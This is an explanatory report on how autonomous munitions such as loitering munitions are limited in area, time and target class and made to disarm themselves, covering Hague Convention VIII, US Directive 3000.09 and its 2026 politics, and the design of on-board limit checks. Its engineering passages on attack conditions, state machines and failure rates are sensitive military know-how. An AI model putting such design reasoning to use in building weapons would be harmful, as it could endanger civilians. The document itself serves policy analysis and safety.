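# Limits on where, when and what autonomous munitions may attack, and how the weapons disarm themselves

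## Autonomous munitions and the idea of limiting them in advance

Once a person has activated it, an autonomous munition selects and attacks a target without further action by an operator. Naval mines are an old and simple kind. A newer kind is the loitering munition, an expendable armed aircraft that waits or searches over an area before it dives on a target. The people who use such weapons do not choose the individual object that the weapon will hit, but before launch they can limit it to a bounded area, a period and a class of targets. Designers can also make the weapon destroy or disable itself when those limits lapse.

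Armed forces already use autonomous weapons, mostly against missiles, radars and warships and mostly where there are no civilians, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Militaries are now interested in using them against more kinds of target and in more kinds of place, and loitering munitions are part of that shift. Using these weapons only in empty sea or sky did much to keep them safe. Over land where people live, safety depends more on limits on where, when and what they may attack.

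### From launch to impact

Suppose a commander believes that an enemy radar of a known type is working somewhere in a stretch of farmland. Its crew keeps moving it, and the commander doesn't know its current position. The commander sends a loitering munition to spend half an hour searching a 4 by 4 km box for that type of radar only.

Before launch, an operator enters the corners of the box, the times when the search may begin and must end, and the type of radar. The munition flies to the box on its own navigation. There, its receiver picks up radio emissions, and its software compares each signal with a stored description of the target, which the ICRC calls a target profile. If a signal matches closely enough while the munition is inside the box and the half hour has not ended, the munition homes in on the source, dives and explodes. An engagement is one such attack, from the selection of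 the target to the weapon's effect. If no radar of that type transmits during the half hour, the search ends without an attack, leaving an armed aircraft that must somehow become safe.

Besides radio emissions, the ICRC lists heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight and sound as possible triggers. The matching may use artificial intelligence, but does not have to. From the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy could detect and attack radar emitters, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). A contact mine has about the crudest possible target profile, which is an object bumping into it.

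### Piloted drones and guided missiles

A remotely piloted drone can look much like a loitering munition, and some aircraft can be used as either. With a piloted drone, a person watches the sensor picture over a radio link and decides on each attack. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, therefore do not count a remotely controlled weapon as autonomous. But they caution that if the software proposes targets and the operator approves them without scrutiny, the weapon may be an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled.

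A homing missile is harder to distinguish from an autonomous munition, because nobody steers it after launch either. A pilot fires at a particular aircraft, then turns away while the missile's seeker follows the target. The difference is that a person chose the target before launch, so the missile is autonomous only in following it. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense policy better known as Directive 3000.09, classes such a missile as "semi-autonomous" because it is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The attack on the radar in the 4 by 4 km box therefore counts as autonomous, since the operator named only a type of target.

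The line between targets selected by a person and targets selected by a weapon is less clear than the definitions suggest. Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when the seeker switches on near the target's expected position. Crews rely on tactics and procedure to make it likely that nothing else is in the seeker's view. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is doubtful that a person selected the ones they find.

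The difference in both cases is how widely the weapon searches and for how long. A missile whose seeker switches on for the last few seconds of flight also has an engagement area and a time window, but both are very small. It may be better to think of the loitering munition as a weapon whose area and window are so large that somebody has to set them deliberately.

### What the user does not know

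According to Boulanin and colleagues, the core problem of autonomous weapons is that the environment triggers them, so the user neither knows nor chooses the exact target, time or place of the attack. The attack happens after the user has decided to use force, in a different place, and against an object the user has never seen.

In the running example, the commander cannot tell when in the half hour the munition will find a radar, or how many radars of the type are in the box, if any. The one that transmits may be in an open field or beside a clinic, and a bus may pull up next to it after launch. Boulanin and colleagues grant that the "fog of war" can also lead users of ordinary weapons to cause harm they did not foresee. But a gunner who fires at a map reference can at least study that one spot, while the commander would have to study every spot where a radar could be, at every moment of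 the half hour.

The ICRC argues that the law of war, which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires limits set in advance. No one makes a fresh decision after the weapon is activated, so users must judge beforehand whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the entire area and period in which the weapon is active. They must allow for changes they can reasonably foresee. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict constraints that reduce the number of possible outcomes.

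The purpose of the limits is to narrow the set of things that could happen until a person can examine it, even though the commander still cannot know which of them will happen. A munition that could fly 100 km from its launcher in any direction could reach about 31,400 square kilometres, an area about the size of Belgium. The box covers 16 square kilometres, roughly a two-thousandth of that. A planning staff can look at recent pictures of the box and mark every house, but it cannot do this for the whole area within range.

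### Three limits and a way to end

The engagement area is the bounded piece of ground, sea or air where the munition may attack, here the box. The time window is the period when it may attack, here half an hour. The target class is the kind of object it may attack, defined by what its sensors can recognise, here one type of radar. Together these are the engagement limits, and any attack must fall within all three.

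The limits on time and area depend on one another. A short time window keeps the staff's information about the area from going out of date, and a small area makes it feasible to have current information. Limiting the target class addresses a different problem, which is that many objects are lawful targets only because of how they are being used at the time. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but has returned to purely civilian use before the strike. A sensor that recognises buses will not detect the change. A military radar, however, is military by nature, so it will very probably still be a lawful target half an hour later.

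The words "as its sensors can recognise it" matter because the munition searches for signals that resemble a stored description, not for enemy radars themselves. A false acceptance occurs when its sensors and software mistake an object outside the target class for one inside it. This may lead to an unintended engagement, which Directive 3000.09 defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage.

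The CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the international talks on lethal autonomous weapons, also mentions the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake on its own. A loitering munition with a single warhead can undertake only one, but a commander who launches twenty of them allows up to twenty engagements.

None of these limits settles what becomes of a munition that finds nothing. It still carries an explosive charge, and it will come down somewhere. Self-disarming is the umbrella word here for three answers:

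- Self-destruction: an automatic mechanism destroys the munition.
- Self-neutralization: an automatic mechanism makes the munition inoperable but leaves it in one piece.
- Self-deactivation: a part that the munition needs, such as a battery, runs out irreversibly.

Boulanin and colleagues describe fail-safe functions that take effect when a weapon leaves its permitted area, exceeds its time limit or malfunctions. Such a function may stop the weapon, destroy it or send it back to a set place.

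### The Hague rules of 1907

Governments set limits on autonomous munitions long before such weapons used software. The ICRC classes mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, and the *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), also known as Hague Convention VIII, required some naval mines and torpedoes to make themselves harmless. Governments signed it on 18 October 1907, and it entered into force on 26 January 1910. In the preamble they conceded that they could not forbid such mines altogether and wanted at least to restrict them, for the sake of peaceful shipping.

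In the text that the State Department publishes, the first article has three rules. An unanchored contact mine must be built to become harmless within one hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it. An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring, and a torpedo must do so once it has missed its target.

These rules correspond quite well to the modern terms. The one-hour limit is a time window. The mooring fixes the engagement area, so a mine adrift has left the area where it was meant to work. A torpedo is allowed one engagement, even if it misses. The convention sets no technical limit on the target class, because a contact mine cannot distinguish a battleship from a fishing boat. The closest equivalent is the second article, which forbids laying mines off the enemy's coast and ports with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping.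 That article restricts the purpose of the person laying the mine, and no mechanism in the mine enforces it.

The convention was legally weak. States without suitable mines had to convert their stock only "as soon as possible", with no deadline, and the rules applied only if every belligerent in a war was a party. The legal study *1907 Hague Convention VIII* concludes that for this and other reasons the convention has never been strictly applicable in any war since, and that it leaves out modern influence mines, which detonate without contact. It still finds that the convention has shaped customary law, the rules that bind states through their general practice. The 1907 rules therefore show that governments considered self-disarming a reasonable demand, but they are poor evidence that the demand worked. Later mine rules offer better evidence because actual failure rates are available for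 them.

### Built in, entered or ordered

Two munitions can be limited to attacking the same type of radar, in the same area, during the same half hour, and still differ greatly in how firmly those limits hold, depending on where the limits reside.

Some limits are built into the weapon. A receiver that senses only radio emissions cannot home in on a silent lorry, whatever anyone enters before launch, and a battery that lasts 40 minutes ends the mission at about that point. Built-in limits often take the form of an interlock, a device or simple fixed rule that blocks arming or attack unless a stated condition holds. They don't depend on a tired operator remembering them, but the designer set them years earlier without knowing the particular place where the weapon would be used.

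Other limits, called mission-entered limits, apply to one mission. Here they are the corners of the box, the start and end of the half hour, and the choice of radar type. Because they are entered for each mission, they can fit the valley, but they also depend on an accurate map and correct typing. If the corners are wrong, the munition will search the wrong box.

A third kind of limit exists only in orders. The commander may forbid a launch until a patrol has confirmed that the farm inside the box is empty, or may require an operator to approve every attack even though the munition could proceed alone. Such limits are common, and Just Security notes that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously but are fielded as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". An order can take account of anything a person can understand, which is far more than a sensor can. But it binds only the people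 who use the munition. If the family returns to the farm ten minutes after launch, the order cannot protect them unless someone has a working link to the munition and the authority to call off the attack. A new order can also remove the limit within hours, and inspecting the weapon will not reveal that the limit ever existed.

Boulanin and colleagues draw a related distinction between measures taken in design, in deployment and in use. They warn that care at the earlier stages cannot replace judgement about the specific attack. They also doubt that limits on the weapon itself will often be enough in real fighting, and would usually add live human supervision and control over the surroundings, such as keeping civilians out. This is a serious doubt, but it is stronger for some harms than for others.

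The radar hunter could mistakenly attack a town 30 km from the box. The area limit should make this impossible, provided that the munition has its own position right. The munition could also stay in the box but attack a civilian weather radar whose signal resembles the one on its list. A narrow target class should make this less likely. Finally, it could attack the right radar, inside the box and within the half hour, and kill a farmer who is walking past. This accident would break none of the limits. For each way of setting and enforcing such limits, we therefore need to ask which harms it rules out, which it only makes rarer, and which it does not affect.

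## What US Defense Department policy requires

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets rules that the department's own offices, services and commands must follow when they design, buy, test or use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, approved the current version, which took effect on 25 January 2023. Because the directive is a policy rather than a statute, the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

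The directive applies to guided munitions that can select targets automatically, which includes the radar hunter searching its 4 by 4 km box. It does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unexploded ordnance or cyber capabilities. The exclusion of mines matters for self-disarming, because governments were already demanding in 1907 that mines disarm themselves. The directive covers the radar hunter while it is flying, but if the munition lands without exploding, it presumably becomes unexploded ordnance and falls under other rules.

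### Time, area and the commander's intentions

The policy's main clause on limits requires testing, training and doctrine to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area", and within other relevant constraints, consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

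In the running example, the commander intends an attack inside the box and within the half hour. If the munition cannot finish its attack within both limits, it must break off or request instructions from an operator. A request needs a working radio link, which the clause does not require, so a munition out of contact can only break off.

The clause requires the weapon to stay within the limits its user intends, but sets no maximum for those limits. A munition that searches 500 square kilometres for ten hours would comply if the commander wanted such a search and the munition kept to it. Whether the limits are tight enough depends on the law of war, the rules of engagement and another requirement of Directive 3000.09, that weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate".

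The policy does not define "engagement" either, which matters for loitering munitions. If an engagement begins only when the weapon selects a target, as the word is used here, the clause covers a dive that lasts seconds but not the half hour of searching before it. The department can hardly have meant that, since the clause would then barely restrict the weapons that most need restricting. It is more natural to read the clause as covering the whole task from activation onwards, but the wording allows either reading.

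This clause does not mention the target class, except perhaps among the "other" constraints. The directive addresses it in a check that senior officials make before development. They must verify that the weapon's design and planned use together account for risks to "non-targets", and the directive gives the weapon's logic for selecting targets as an example of what they should examine. For the radar hunter, non-targets would include a civilian weather radar that resembles the one on its list and a farmer walking past.

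Because the check covers design and planned use together, strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. A munition that cannot tell a weather radar from a military one might still pass if its users plan to launch it only where there are no weather radars. That is a reasonable way to run a weapons programme, but the limit is then set only by orders and not built into the weapon.

### Failure and acceptable risk

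The directive repeatedly requires the department to minimize "the probability and consequences of failures". It defines a failure broadly, as any real or perceived loss of intended function, and the causes it lists include human error, coding errors, lost communications, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. A developer must therefore count it as a failure if an enemy decoy draws the radar hunter onto the wrong object, just as if a software fault had caused the error.

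The definition uses "minimizing" in a much less demanding sense than the word suggests. The department must reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The definition expressly excludes seeking "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

It is sensible for the directive to allow some risk of attacking the wrong thing, because only a munition that never attacks can avoid that risk entirely. If engineers make a radar-hunting munition demand a closer match between a signal and the stored description, it will make fewer false acceptances but will also ignore more real enemy radars. Somebody has to choose a balance between the two, as the directive makes clear, but it does not give a number for "acceptable" or specify how to count errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that a munition attacks a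 wrong object once in 500 launches. That may be tolerable for a commander who launches one, but an army that launches 5,000 in a war should expect about ten such attacks. The directive does not specify whether the risk per launch or the expected total has to be acceptable.

The directive requires the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. The directive itself contains no threshold, so in practice the officials who approve each weapon have to decide what is acceptable.

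"Unintended engagement" includes collateral damage only where the damage exceeds what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. If a munition hits the right radar but also kills a farmer, the death is not an unintended engagement, and the weapon has not failed, as long as the commander had weighed the risk to passers-by beforehand and lawfully accepted it. A low rate of unintended engagements would therefore show that the weapon does what its users expect, but not how many civilians it kills.

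### Why a type of tank is not a target group

Directive 3000.09 accepts a tank formation as a "specific target group", but not a model of tank, because of what the operator knows about each. A formation is a fixed set of vehicles. Someone has seen it or has a report of it, and can ask where it is, what is next to it and whether attacking it would be lawful. A model of tank is a description that also fits tanks the operator has never heard of, including one parked beside a hospital or one that friendly troops have captured and now drive. An operator who enters a model leaves the weapon to find the individual tank. Under the directive, that step is target selection, which a person must perform in a semi-autonomous weapon.

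Limits on area and time can make a weapon semi-autonomous, at least in combination with a known target. This is how missiles that lock on only after launch can still qualify. A limit on the target class, however narrow, is not enough by itself.

If a reconnaissance drone has just filmed one radar in a clearing, and the operator sends a munition whose receiver switches on over that clearing for ten seconds, a person has selected that radar. If the munition instead searches 16 square kilometres for half an hour, nobody has selected the target. The directive gives no figure for the search time or area that separates the two cases. A programme office that wants to avoid the senior review has some reason to argue that its weapon is semi-autonomous.

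### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

Most autonomous weapons need unanimous approval from three senior officials, first before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. Formal development begins fairly late. For smaller programmes, it starts after the preliminary design review, when engineers have presumably settled many design choices. Fielding means operational use, so a developer can test a prototype or take it on exercises before the second approval.

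Before development, the officials verify that the weapon's design will allow human judgement, keep engagements within the intended time and area, and account for non-targets. They also need to see a preliminary legal review and plans for realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts. Before fielding, they check the test results and confirm that operators are trained, the legal review is complete, and there is a system for noticing when the weapon's surroundings or use have changed in ways that could cause failures. The developers must also have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it starts to behave in unintended ways.

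The item on time and area limits appears only in the list for the review before development. It would seem more useful in the list for the later review, because only tests of a finished weapon can show whether it stays within those limits. The second list doesn't require officials to check this, but they will probably see the results anyway, because the general policy requires tests to give confidence that the weapon stays within the limits.

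An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures come to "substantially differ" from what officials approved. This is the directive's main protection against the gradual widening of a class limit. Adding a second type of radar to the munition's library changes its targets, and moving it from desert to farmland changes its surroundings. Whether either change is substantial is a matter of judgement, and a military service can ask a working group of officials from across the department for advice.

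Directive 3000.09 exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- autonomous weapons under an operator's supervision that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks;
- autonomous weapons under supervision that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
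- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only attacks on materiel (equipment, not people). The two defensive exemptions are for weapons that shoot down incoming missiles. Users of these weapons know the surroundings well, and operators can intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. The radar-hunting munition fits none of the four exemptions because it goes out over land to search for a target. An exempt weapon goes through ordinary procurement without approval from the three officials, but it must still meet the general policy, including the clause on time and area.

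Any one of four senior officials may also ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require the department to publish it. With a waiver, three fewer people check that the munition can keep to its limits, but the separate clause on time and area still applies, as does the duty to test.

### What the directive leaves out

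The directive sets no maximum search area or time and no minimum reliability. It also does not limit how many engagements a weapon may carry out or how many munitions a commander may launch together. This is partly because it covers ship defences, tanks and loitering munitions, and no single figure could suit them all. But even among loitering munitions, one that searches a field and one that searches a province could both comply.

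The directive also does not require munitions to self-destruct, self-neutralize or self-deactivate. The duty to "terminate the engagement" stops the attack but does not specify what happens to the warhead. The closest provision is one of the department's five ethical principles for AI, repeated in the directive, which calls for the ability "to disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended behaviour. But this principle concerns AI capabilities, which a radar-hunting munition may not have, and running out of fuel without finding a target is not unintended behaviour. A munition that ends its search on time and falls to the ground with a live fuse could therefore comply with the entire directive.

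### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The department issued the first version of the policy in November 2012, and in 2017 updated only titles and references. That text required weapons to complete engagements "in a timeframe" that matched their users' intentions, but did not mention where. In 2023, the department added the words "geographic area" to both the general policy and the list for the review before development.

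| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on completing an engagement | Intended timeframe | Intended timeframe, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| Risks to non-targets | No separate check | A check before formal development |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A discrete group; a type of target does not qualify |
| "Minimizing" failure | No explanation | Reaching acceptable levels of risk |
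| Lost radio link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets | No such rule |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Those defending crewed platforms and bases | Also those defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Waiver for urgent need | Could not remove the legal review | No such exception |

The changes in the upper rows mostly tighten the policy. Before 2023, a developer could have argued that all tanks of one model formed a specific target group, so a weapon that hunted them was semi-autonomous and exempt from the senior review. The 2023 definition rules out that argument. Under the 2012 text, a munition that drifted out of its area would have breached only the looser requirement to "function as anticipated".

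The changes in the lower rows of the table loosen the policy, though two of them do so by less than they appear to. The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on drones to be designed so that they would not start choosing their own targets when communications failed. Under the 2023 definitions, a weapon meant to do this has an autonomous mode, so it needs the senior review, and the reviewers may allow or reject it. A waiver does not remove the need for legal reviews, because another part of the 2023 text separately requires the military services to carry them out. The 2012 version was clearer and left lawyers less to work out under time pressure.

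The 2023 policy requires testing and training to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will behave as required, whereas the 2012 version required them to "ensure" it. The new wording sets a lower standard, but it more accurately describes what testing can do.

### Criticism and defence of the 2023 text

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty requiring meaningful human control over the use of force, criticised the revised directive. The directive falls short of such control in two ways. It permits attacks on targets that no person has selected, so "appropriate levels" of judgement can be very low for some weapons. It also gives other countries little assurance, because officials can waive or rewrite it. The loosened rules on lost links and waivers strengthen the second objection in particular.

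Michael Horowitz, who led the update as director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters on the day of its release that it was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch had not yet published its review. Horowitz said the directive sets out requirements and does not prohibit any particular weapon. One aim of the revision was to make the language clear enough for people inside and outside the Pentagon to understand it the same way. Asked why the directive still did not cover cyber weapons, he told DefenseScoop that other policies already governed them (*Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

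Horowitz and Human Rights Watch could agree that the directive bans nothing, but they differ over whether a government should ban some of these weapons in advance or examine each one as it comes. Advocates and experts who talked to Breaking Defense after the revision thought it would help developers, because the new flowchart and working group showed how to get a weapon approved. They found no major new limits in it. That seems to understate the effect of the words "geographic area", but only slightly, because the commander decides how large the area is.

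### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM-11. It gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that to keep the policy up to date with AI, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the memorandum also directed the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. Its wording leaves unclear whether the senior reviews count as such a barrier.

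The president's 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. No new version appears to have come out by early December, so the January 2023 text still seems to be in force.

Analysts disagree about how much the new version should change. CSIS argues that the definitions should cover not only the drone or loitering munition but also the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, which it considers a weapon system itself. Just Security holds that the existing definitions need an update but no overhaul. The question matters for engagement limits because, if one program assigns boxes and target types to twenty munitions, a mistake in the program puts all twenty in the wrong place, even if each stays within its limits. The 2023 text excludes systems that are "not weapon systems", and a developer might try to claim that exclusion for planning software.

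### The defence bills in Congress

Some members of Congress wanted to set the rules by law rather than leave them to the Pentagon. Just Security reports that five senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026, ahead of the Senate committee's work on the annual defence authorization bill. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill went furthest in restricting the weapons themselves and would bar the department from deploying most fully autonomous ones, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. In July, Representative Don Beyer and colleagues from both parties proposed a separate law on human oversight, according to Axios's *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

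Senator Mark Kelly's amendment to write Directive 3000.09 into law got further than any other proposal. The Senate Armed Services Committee adopted it in June and voted 18 to 9 to send the bill containing it to the Senate, with Kelly voting against the bill. According to Small Wars Journal, the amendment would in effect override the president's order by preventing the Pentagon from removing people from the decision to attack.

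That probably overstates what the 2023 text protects, since it already allows a munition to choose and attack a target with no further human decision. If Congress made the text law, a later administration could not unilaterally drop the senior reviews or the clause on time and area. A law that copied the text unchanged would also keep the undefined "acceptable levels" and the waiver, so the limits would be no tighter than they are now.

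The House draft updated the policies on autonomous weapons but, unlike the Senate's, did not strengthen the requirements for human oversight, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Senate NDAA draft strengthens human oversight of autonomous weapons*. On 22 July the House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines. Republican leaders planned to merge it later with a disputed measure on voter eligibility, Breaking Defense reported in *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). This plan gave opponents a reason unrelated to weapons to resist the bill.

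The bill did not reach the Senate floor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a motion to end debate on whether to take it up won 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 it needed. The majority leader kept open the option of another vote. By 18 September, according to the watchdog group POGO, the two chambers were about to start negotiating a joint text, and the Senate might enter the talks with only its committee's version. That version includes Kelly's amendment, so the amendment could survive without a vote of the full Senate, but the negotiators could also drop it.

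The bill's contents still seemed undecided on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress was urging Congress to include safeguards in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Both bills will lapse if the House and Senate do not finish before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September, and a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's planners want it to have powers like those of a military service, including authority to buy equipment. The 2023 directive lists the organisations that must submit autonomous weapons for senior review: the military departments, the defense agencies and Special Operations Command, which already buys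 some of its own equipment. The new command is not on that list, so the drafters of the next version will have to decide whether to add it.

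## How a munition checks its limits before attacking

Directive 3000.09 leaves developers to work out how a weapon detects that it cannot stay within its limits. The limits an operator enters on a screen pass through several pieces of equipment before they can stop an attack. An error along the way can give the munition the wrong limits, which it would then follow exactly.

### From the planning screen to the dive

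In the running example, planning software converts the box, the half hour and the radar type into coordinates, times and a reference to a stored signal description, and the crew loads them into the munition. If the crew can then read the limits back out of the munition and see them on a map, they can catch a corrupted or outdated file, but not a box that the planner drew around the wrong valley. A second person has to compare the map with the commander's order to catch that mistake.

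The launcher should not release the munition unless the munition has a position, a time and a complete set of limits. In flight, the software keeps checking the limits because position and time keep changing. It makes the last check just before the warhead arms or the dive begins.

Golden Horde is a US Air Force programme for bombs that share information and divide targets among themselves. For its first flight test, a mission planner preloaded the rules of engagement. According to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, the bombs detected a GPS jammer, determined from the rules that it was not the highest-priority target, and selected two others. But someone had loaded the wrong software, so the new target locations never reached the navigation system, and the bombs hit a preset "failsafe" location. The team had fixed the fault by the second test, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force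 Base's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration*.

In that test the rules were right and the bombs applied them correctly, but the decision-making part had no working connection to the steering. An engagement limit could fail in the same way if a check ruled out an attack but the result never reached the software that starts the dive. Testing each part separately would not reveal this fault.

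### Brimstone's search area

The British Brimstone missile is a well-documented example of limits set before launch. The Royal Air Force brought it into service in 2005 to destroy tanks and other armoured vehicles. In one of its original modes, the missile operates without any help from the aircraft after launch. It flies to a preset area, which CSIS calls a "kill box", searches the ground with a small radar, and attacks a vehicle its software recognises.

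*The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland 2006), a briefing by an RAF squadron's weapons leader, lists the data for each shot: the target's position, the points where the search starts and stops, the point where the missile destroys itself, and the type of attack. The missile does not look for targets until it reaches the start point, so it can fly safely over friendly troops. If it has found no target by the stop point, it stops looking and then destroys itself at the last point. These limits are distances along the flight path, but they also limit the time, because a supersonic missile with a range of at most 20 km is in the air for only about a minute.

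A missile sometimes checks limits that it calculated itself rather than limits that a person entered. In an area attack, several missiles share one target position, and each calculates its search area from that position, its own number and the order of release. An error in that calculation could send one missile to search the wrong ground even if the crew entered everything correctly.

In the RAF's 2005 trials, 21 of 22 missiles hit. This shows that Brimstone usually finds a target in its search area, but not how reliably it ignores vehicles outside. Testing that would require placing vehicles it would otherwise attack just outside the area. By the end of 2008 the RAF had also added a laser seeker to let a person guide the missile onto a chosen target, which the trade website Army Technology says was meant to reduce the possibility of collateral damage. Apparently the RAF did not think a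 programmed search area and a radar able to recognise armoured vehicles were enough for the wars it was then fighting. The hit rate of over 98 per cent that CSIS reports for Libya in 2011 came after this change, so it is weak evidence for the autonomous mode. The manufacturer, MBDA, still offers a fire-and-forget mode alongside two that use the laser, according to its *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2023).

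### One rule with four conditions

The radar hunter should attack only if all of this is true:

*position inside the area AND time inside the window AND object in the class AND safety device armed*

The safety device is the part of the fuze that prevents the warhead from exploding too early. The munition may attack only if it passes every check, so a single failure blocks the attack, however clear the other results are. A system that combined the checks into one score would be more dangerous, because an excellent signal match could make up for a position 200 m outside the permitted area.

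"Position" could mean the munition's or the target's, and a munition inside the box can pick up a radar outside it. The rule should therefore use the target's position or, better still, the expected point of impact. Army Technology reports that a crew can limit Brimstone either way, by programming it to stop searching beyond a certain area or to accept a target only within one. The time check must also allow for the dive, so a munition whose dive lasts eight seconds must start it at least eight seconds before the window closes.

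Some mistaken attacks can be prevented by only one of the four conditions. If the munition finds a civilian weather radar inside the box during the half hour, the area and time conditions are met, so only the class check can prevent an attack, and the risk is as high as that check's error rate. The risk is lower when both the area check and the class check would have to fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that a navigation error carries the munition to a town 30 km away on one mission in 10,000, and that one time in 100 it finds a signal there resembling its target. It would then attack the town on about one mission in a million.

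### Safe, searching, committed, terminated

Engineers often describe such a system as a state machine, a list of the states it can be in and the events that move it between them. A simple version for the radar hunter has four states.

| State | What the munition does | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Flies to the box and ignores all signals | Starts searching, or terminates |
| Searching | Compares signals with its target description | Commits to a target, or terminates |
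| Committed | Dives at one object | Hits it, resumes searching, or terminates |
| Terminated | Can no longer attack | Nothing |

The munition moves from safe to searching when it is inside the box, the window is open, and its equipment passes its tests. If the window closes before it arrives, it terminates. While searching, it commits to a target only when all four conditions hold. It terminates when the half hour ends, an operator recalls it, or a serious fault appears. If wind carries it out of the box, the mission need not end, because the area condition becomes false and blocks any attack until the munition is back inside.

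A committed munition repeats the checks during the dive. If the radar stops transmitting and the munition loses it, the munition may climb and search again. If the window has closed or an operator has called off the attack, the munition must terminate. It should never be able to leave the terminated state, because if a clock glitch could send it back to searching, its mission would have no dependable end.

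Four states allow twelve possible changes from one to another, and this design permits six. Testers can try to force each of the other six, especially a jump from safe straight to committed. In its directive, the Department of Defense calls the full set of possible changes a "state transition matrix". After a software update, tests have to identify any new states, and a changed matrix may require retesting the whole weapon.

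At some point in its dive, the munition can no longer turn away in time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet crashed but cannot brake in time to avoid it. The paper therefore distinguishes states that break no rule now from the smaller set in which the system can still avoid breaking one later.

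In the same example for the munition, again with invented figures, it dives from 400 metres away at 50 metres per second, so it hits after eight seconds. It needs two seconds to pull clear, so a command to turn away must arrive within six seconds. If the operator takes two seconds to react and the radio link adds another, the operator has to see the farmer within three seconds of the start of the dive. A slower or longer dive would lengthen this period, but it would also give the enemy more time to react. The deadline for disarming the warhead may be later, because a device that stops it from exploding could still work when the munition can no longer avoid hitting the target.

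### Why two checks can be simple and one often cannot

For a rectangular box whose sides run north–south and east–west, the area check makes four comparisons to confirm that the position is not too far north, south, east or west. The time check needs two more. An engineer can write both checks in a few lines of fixed code, read every line, and test values on both sides of each limit. Even correct code can give the wrong answer if the position or time it receives is wrong.

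The class check has to turn thousands of measurements into a judgement such as "this is a tank". No one can describe how a tank looks from every angle, half hidden by trees or covered in netting, so developers often train a model on examples. They can measure how often the model is right on test pictures, but they can't prove it correct without a complete description of a tank to check it against. Its error rate can also change in surroundings that were not in the tests.

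The directive partly reflects this difference. It requires the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for all parts of a weapon that do not use AI, and treats requirements for AI separately. The area and time checks fall under the non-AI requirements if designers keep them out of the AI software.

### Keeping the simple checks independent

A simple check offers little protection if it depends on the complicated software it is supposed to restrain. Suppose a munition estimates its position with a learned model that matches camera pictures to a map. The area check may still consist of four comparisons, but an error by the model can let the munition pass the check when it is 10 km from the permitted box. If the same model also recognises targets, one unfamiliar landscape could cause both errors at once. The one-in-a-million figure for the distant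 town would then be far too low, because multiplying the two error rates assumes that the errors are independent.

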